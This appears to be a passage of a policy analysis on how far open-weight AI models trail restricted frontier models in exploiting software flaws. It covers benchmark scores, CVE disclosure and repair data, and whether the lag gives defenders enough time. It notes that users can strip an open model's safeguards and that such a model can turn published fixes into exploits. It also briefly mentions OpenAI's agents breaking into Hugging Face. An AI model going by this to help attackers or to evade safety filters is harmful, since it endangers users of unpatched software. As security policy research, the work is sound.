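| A4, mostly correct | June 2025: the XBOW agent, with 72% of 886 closed reports genuine | April 2026: an agent using Kimi K2.5 that found flaws in Chrome | 9.9 months |
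| A4, expert accuracy | August 2025: a system for Android apps, with 97% of its reported zero-days confirmed | October 2026: DeepSeek V4 Pro with published tools, with 94.5% of its reports true | 13.7 months |

Lbath and colleagues call these delays upper bounds, because a model may have an ability for months before someone builds the right tools around it, tries it on real code and publishes the result. For example, AISI had tested V4-Pro by July, three months before the October result. But closed systems may also have worked before anyone wrote about them, which would make the real delay longer. The numbers are upper bounds only if the wait for publication is usually longer for open-weight systems than for closed ones. This is plausible, since a company selling a closed system has a good reason to announce it quickly.

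The delays also depend on very few cases. XBOW's staff reviewed its reports before submitting them, and if that disqualifies the June 2025 result, the first delay falls from 9.9 months to 7.8. The 13.7-month delay depends on a single October study.

None of the four systems in the table was a restricted 2026 model. Mythos Preview set a higher standard in May, when independent firms confirmed 90.6% of 1,752 assessed findings, many in code that people had checked for years. By 7 November, Lbath and colleagues had found no public or open-weight system that matched this result on real software. So for the ability closest to what the restricted tiers protect, the lag is more than five months and still growing.

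AI agents proposed these ratings after searching about 53,000 sources and reading the most relevant ones, and a script checked that their quotations appeared in the sources. Two of the researchers then scored the 16 most recent combinations of task and access level themselves and agreed with the agents on ten. They wrote down their preferences, had the agents rescore everything and reviewed each result, after which they agreed with the agents on 15 of the 16. Agreement rose partly because the agents had been given the reviewers' own rules, so the increase doesn't show that another team would reach the same ratings. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed.

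### GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, two months after GLM-5.2. Its model card, *GLM-5.3*, says that the two models share a base model and that all the gains came from further training, during which cyber ability "developed faster than we expected". The table uses Z.ai's figures. The ExploitGym rows count the tasks that a model completed in two hours and in six hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos 5 | GLM-5.3 as a share of Mythos 5 |
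|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 78.1% | 83.8% | 101% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 40.0% | 78.0% | 70% |
| ExploitGym, 2 hours | 29 | 105 | 80 | 181 | 58% |
| ExploitGym, 6 hours | 39 | 130 | 120 | 247 | 53% |

GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known flaws, but many models now score near that test's ceiling, so the result doesn't show that GLM-5.3 had caught up. On ExploitGym, which requires a working exploit, GLM-5.3 completed 58% as many tasks as Mythos 5 in two hours. With six hours, Mythos 5 completed 66 more tasks than it had in two, while GLM-5.3 completed only 25 more. The gap therefore widened, and an attacker willing to wait would still have been much better off with Mythos 5, the restricted model.

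Z.ai labels the comparison column "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)", but its CyberGym and ExploitBench scores are the ones Anthropic published for Mythos 5 without safeguards. When Fable 5 came out, its classifiers sent nearly all such requests to Opus 4.8, which scored lower than GLM-5.3 on every row. A hostile user could therefore get more help from GLM-5.3 than from Fable 5's original fallback, and would have no filter to get around.

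The ExploitGym comparison isn't exact. Z.ai used 869 tasks, compared with 898 in the original test, and calculated the time limits from typical model speeds instead of measuring elapsed time. It assumed 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3, another Chinese model, so Kimi K3 could produce only about a third as much text in the same two hours. These choices could change the exact scores but are unlikely to explain why GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 on one test and fell so far behind on another.

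Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with the older Mythos Preview on flaws in a browser engine. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview in 14%. If the attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about 3 percentage points in GLM-5.3's favour to 7 in Mythos Preview's. Attempts on the same flaw are not independent, so the true uncertainty is larger. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and might benefit from making open-weight models look dangerous, but the result also suggests that its restriction on Mythos Preview lost much of its value within five months.

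Lbath and colleagues also report that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model so far, about four months behind the US frontier. That would make it roughly equal to the best models of April, including Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6–7 months on its cyber index, which would place GLM-5.3 nearer to the best closed models of January or February. The two estimates conflict on whether GLM-5.3 fully matched the April jump. It may have matched it in exploiting browser engines but not across the wider range of tasks in Epoch AI's index.

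Epoch AI also ran a test closer to a real attack. Browser developers often publish a fix in their source code before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases that needed only one click from the victim. Each cost roughly $1,000. In April, AI developers had treated the ability to do this kind of work as a reason to withhold a model.

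### Kimi K3 and the unevenness of the lag

Four weeks before GLM-5.3, the strongest open-weight model was Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested it jointly and found that it achieved arbitrary code execution on none of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the most capable models did so on 20 on average. Zero out of 41 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 9%, so Kimi K3 may have had some ability to do this, but it was far behind. Its overall score on the test was 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and, according to The Decoder, an average of 76.2% for the leading American models.

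Kimi K3 did better on The Last Ones. It completed the attack in one of ten runs and reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Its average was close to the 16 steps of Opus 4.6, a model about five months older. Intruders can often get by with stolen passwords and known tools, so it is unsurprising that Kimi K3 could attack a weakly defended network but could not take over a browser engine.

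In July, Kimi K3's ExploitBench result made Mythos Preview's main ability seem still out of reach of open-weight models. By the end of August, anyone could download GLM-5.3. An average lag of several months can hide a sudden jump like this, which resembles the jump in Anthropic's own models between February and April.

Developers can slow the spread of an open-weight model only before they release it. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Vetted security partners took part in the evaluation, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Users who run their own copy can remove all these safeguards. The two-week delay also adds little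 to a head start of several months.

Z.ai objected to restricted access much as OpenAI had in April, arguing that open-source developers and small security teams should have advanced defensive tools too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. It also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders because a hospital can't change tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can. Both points can be true, since a downloadable model is most useful to people who can act quickly on its findings.

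### Vulnerability, repair and attack records

If AI has made flaws easier to find and exploit, public data should eventually show it. Lbath and colleagues examined more than 300,000 records in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities, along with data on repairs and attacks.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities disclosed, January to October | 39,638 in 2025 | 89,749 |
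| Share with a severity rating of High or Critical | 46% in 2025 | 56% from July to October |
| People and organisations credited with a find, January to October | 3,987 in 2025 | 10,326 |
| Median time from report to repair | 96–119 days in each year since 2016 | Within the same range |
| Median time from disclosure to a listed attack | 2–5 days in each year since 2022 | Within the same range |

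There were 2.3 times as many disclosures as in the same months of 2025, and the number was still rising in October. Among records where the age of the code is known, severe flaws at least ten years old were disclosed 6 to 11 times as often from July to October as in 2025. Outside the Linux kernel, the age is known for only 2–3% of records, so this increase may not be typical of all software.

The repair figures come from a sample of 1,417 cases handled by the Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to software companies and gives them 120 days to fix them. A deadline like this tends to keep the median repair time steady, because companies aim to finish just before it. No AI system is credited in any of the sampled cases, so the sample provides little evidence about how companies cope with AI-generated reports. The median repair time in the latest quarter was 148 days, but that quarter included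 only 28 repaired cases. In 2026, Chrome's developers fixed flaws reported by outsiders in 36–45 days, and those whose reports named an AI system in 16–26 days.

A stable median also leaves out flaws that nobody has repaired. By early November, maintainers had fixed the flaws in 464 of 1,871 reports that a security firm had reviewed for Anthropic (25%) and 165 of the 3,216 that Anthropic had sent directly (5%). They had also fixed 506 of 2,118 from OpenAI's Patch the Planet (24%) and 82 of 87 from Google's Big Sleep (94%), which sends a small number of selected reports. Many of the bulk reports were recent, and the programs differ in how serious and accurate their reports are, so the percentages aren't a fair comparison of methods. The counts do show a large backlog of flaws that finders know about and maintainers haven't repaired.

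For attacks, Lbath and colleagues measured how soon after disclosure a flaw joined the US government's list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. Of the flaws added within 90 days, between 24% and 30% were on the list by the day of disclosure, with no trend. The security company Mandiant instead measures the average time from a fix to the first observed attack. That fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023, before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. In 2025 it was about −7 days, meaning that the first observed attack came about a week before the fix on average.

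### What the records can't show about AI or restriction

The rise in disclosures is consistent with what AI models can now do, but it is hard to say how much of it they caused. Records that name an AI system as the finder rose from 268 in all of 2025 to 2,290 in the first ten months of 2026. If none of those extra records would exist without AI, then AI caused at least about 4% of the increase in disclosures. It could have caused more, because most records don't name any tool. The severity data don't show how much AI contributed either. Records that credit an AI system were about as likely to be severe as others from the same organisations, and the share of severe records had been growing since 2023.

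Some evidence suggests that software owners benefited most. Disclosures by companies and projects about their own products rose 2.8-fold, while those by outside researchers and similar groups rose 1.6-fold. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Google's Chrome team and the Linux kernel developers, accounted for two-thirds of the total increase. Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation are Glasswing partners, so restricted models may have helped. But they also had general models, and they may have searched harder in 2026 because they expected attackers to do the same. To isolate the effect of restricted access, researchers would need to compare organisations that differed only in whether they had it.

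The unchanged time to attack is even weaker evidence about whether restricting the strongest models worked. It could mean that restriction worked, that attackers were slow to adopt AI, or that the official list omits many of their attacks. The median can also stay the same while the number of attacks grows. If attackers exploited 200 flaws one year and 400 the next, and half of each year's flaws were added to the list within three days, the median would be three days in both years.

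The attack data also stop too early to show any wave of attacks with open-weight models in the autumn. They cover flaws disclosed up to mid-July, and Z.ai didn't release GLM-5.3's weights until late August. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of that period, didn't come out until 16 June and was only about level with Opus 4.6, which could rarely write an exploit.

### Is the lag long enough for defenders?

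A head start is useful only if defenders can find flaws, repair them and install the repairs before open-weight models catch up. Suppose that a defender with a restricted model finds a flaw $t$ months after the model's release. If the repair takes $r$ months, installing it takes $d$, and the lag is $L$, the defender finishes in time only if

$$t \le L - r - d.$$

The repair records put $r$ at about 3 to 4 months. For $d$, Lbath and colleagues cite a 2019 study of large organisations, in which a desktop software update could take more than six months to reach 90% of machines.

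| Case | Lag | Repair | Installation | Latest time to find the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company software, central estimate | 8 months | 3.5 | 6 | 1.5 months before the release |
| Company software, longest lag in the interval | 10 months | 3.2 | 6 | 0.8 months after |
| Company software, CAISI's lag for GLM-5.3 | 4 months | 3.5 | 6 | 5.5 months before |
| Browser with automatic updates | 8 months | 1.3 | 0.9 | 5.8 months after |

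With a lag of eight months, the defender would have to find the flaw six weeks before the restricted model existed. Even at the top of the interval, only flaws found in the first few weeks would be safe in time. The browser row uses Chrome's repair times and an older study in which silent updates fixed half the vulnerable machines in 27 days. This row is somewhat optimistic because half is a much lower target than 90%, but it suggests that eight months is plenty of time for software that updates itself.

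The table understates how useful the head start is for companies, because many machines get an update long before the slowest tenth do. If a repair is ready after 3.5 months, organisations still have 4.5 months to install it before an eight-month lag ends. Those that install it in that time are protected, even if others aren't. But for the flaws in the backlog of bulk reports, $r$ may be much longer than four months, and no realistic lag would then be enough.

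Slow repairs used to matter less because two people seldom found the same flaw. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held zero-days each year, which implies a risk of roughly 4% over eight months. The risk is probably higher when many people use similar models to search the same code. In October, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a common language for websites, within six weeks, and someone tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. More than a third of the Linux flaws that OpenAI's agents found in October were already known.

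Publishing a fix also helps attackers, as the Firefox experiment shows. Once open-weight models can turn a fix into an exploit, attackers don't need to find the flaw themselves, and every machine still waiting for the update is at risk. Until open-weight models catch up, restricting the strongest models keeps most attackers from using this shortcut. After that, defenders have to install updates faster. Lbath and colleagues recommend installing updates by default and conclude that defenders should assume attackers have these capabilities.

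### No measured lag in biology

There appears to be no published estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in dangerous biology. AISI tested only cyber skills in its July study and says the results don't support conclusions about other abilities. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* used external data to put the general gap at four to eight months, but gave no separate figure for biology. Epoch AI puts the general lag in 2026 at four months, compared with its estimate of six to seven months for cyber, so a model's general level doesn't reliably predict its lag in a particular field.

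CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American comparison models. This finding does not show whether GLM-5.2's answers would help anyone.

In biology, the lag between closed and open-weight models would be easy to calculate from written tests, but the result could be misleading. Chatbots from mid-2025 beat virologists on such tests but gave novices no measurable advantage in completing the laboratory sequence. Repeating a harmless laboratory trial with an open-weight model and a closed one would give a better estimate. Many leading specialised models of DNA and proteins are already open-weight, so the relevant delay for them may be the time someone needs to restore the data their developers left out. Biology also has no equivalent of the CVE list that might reveal a rise in dangerous attempts.
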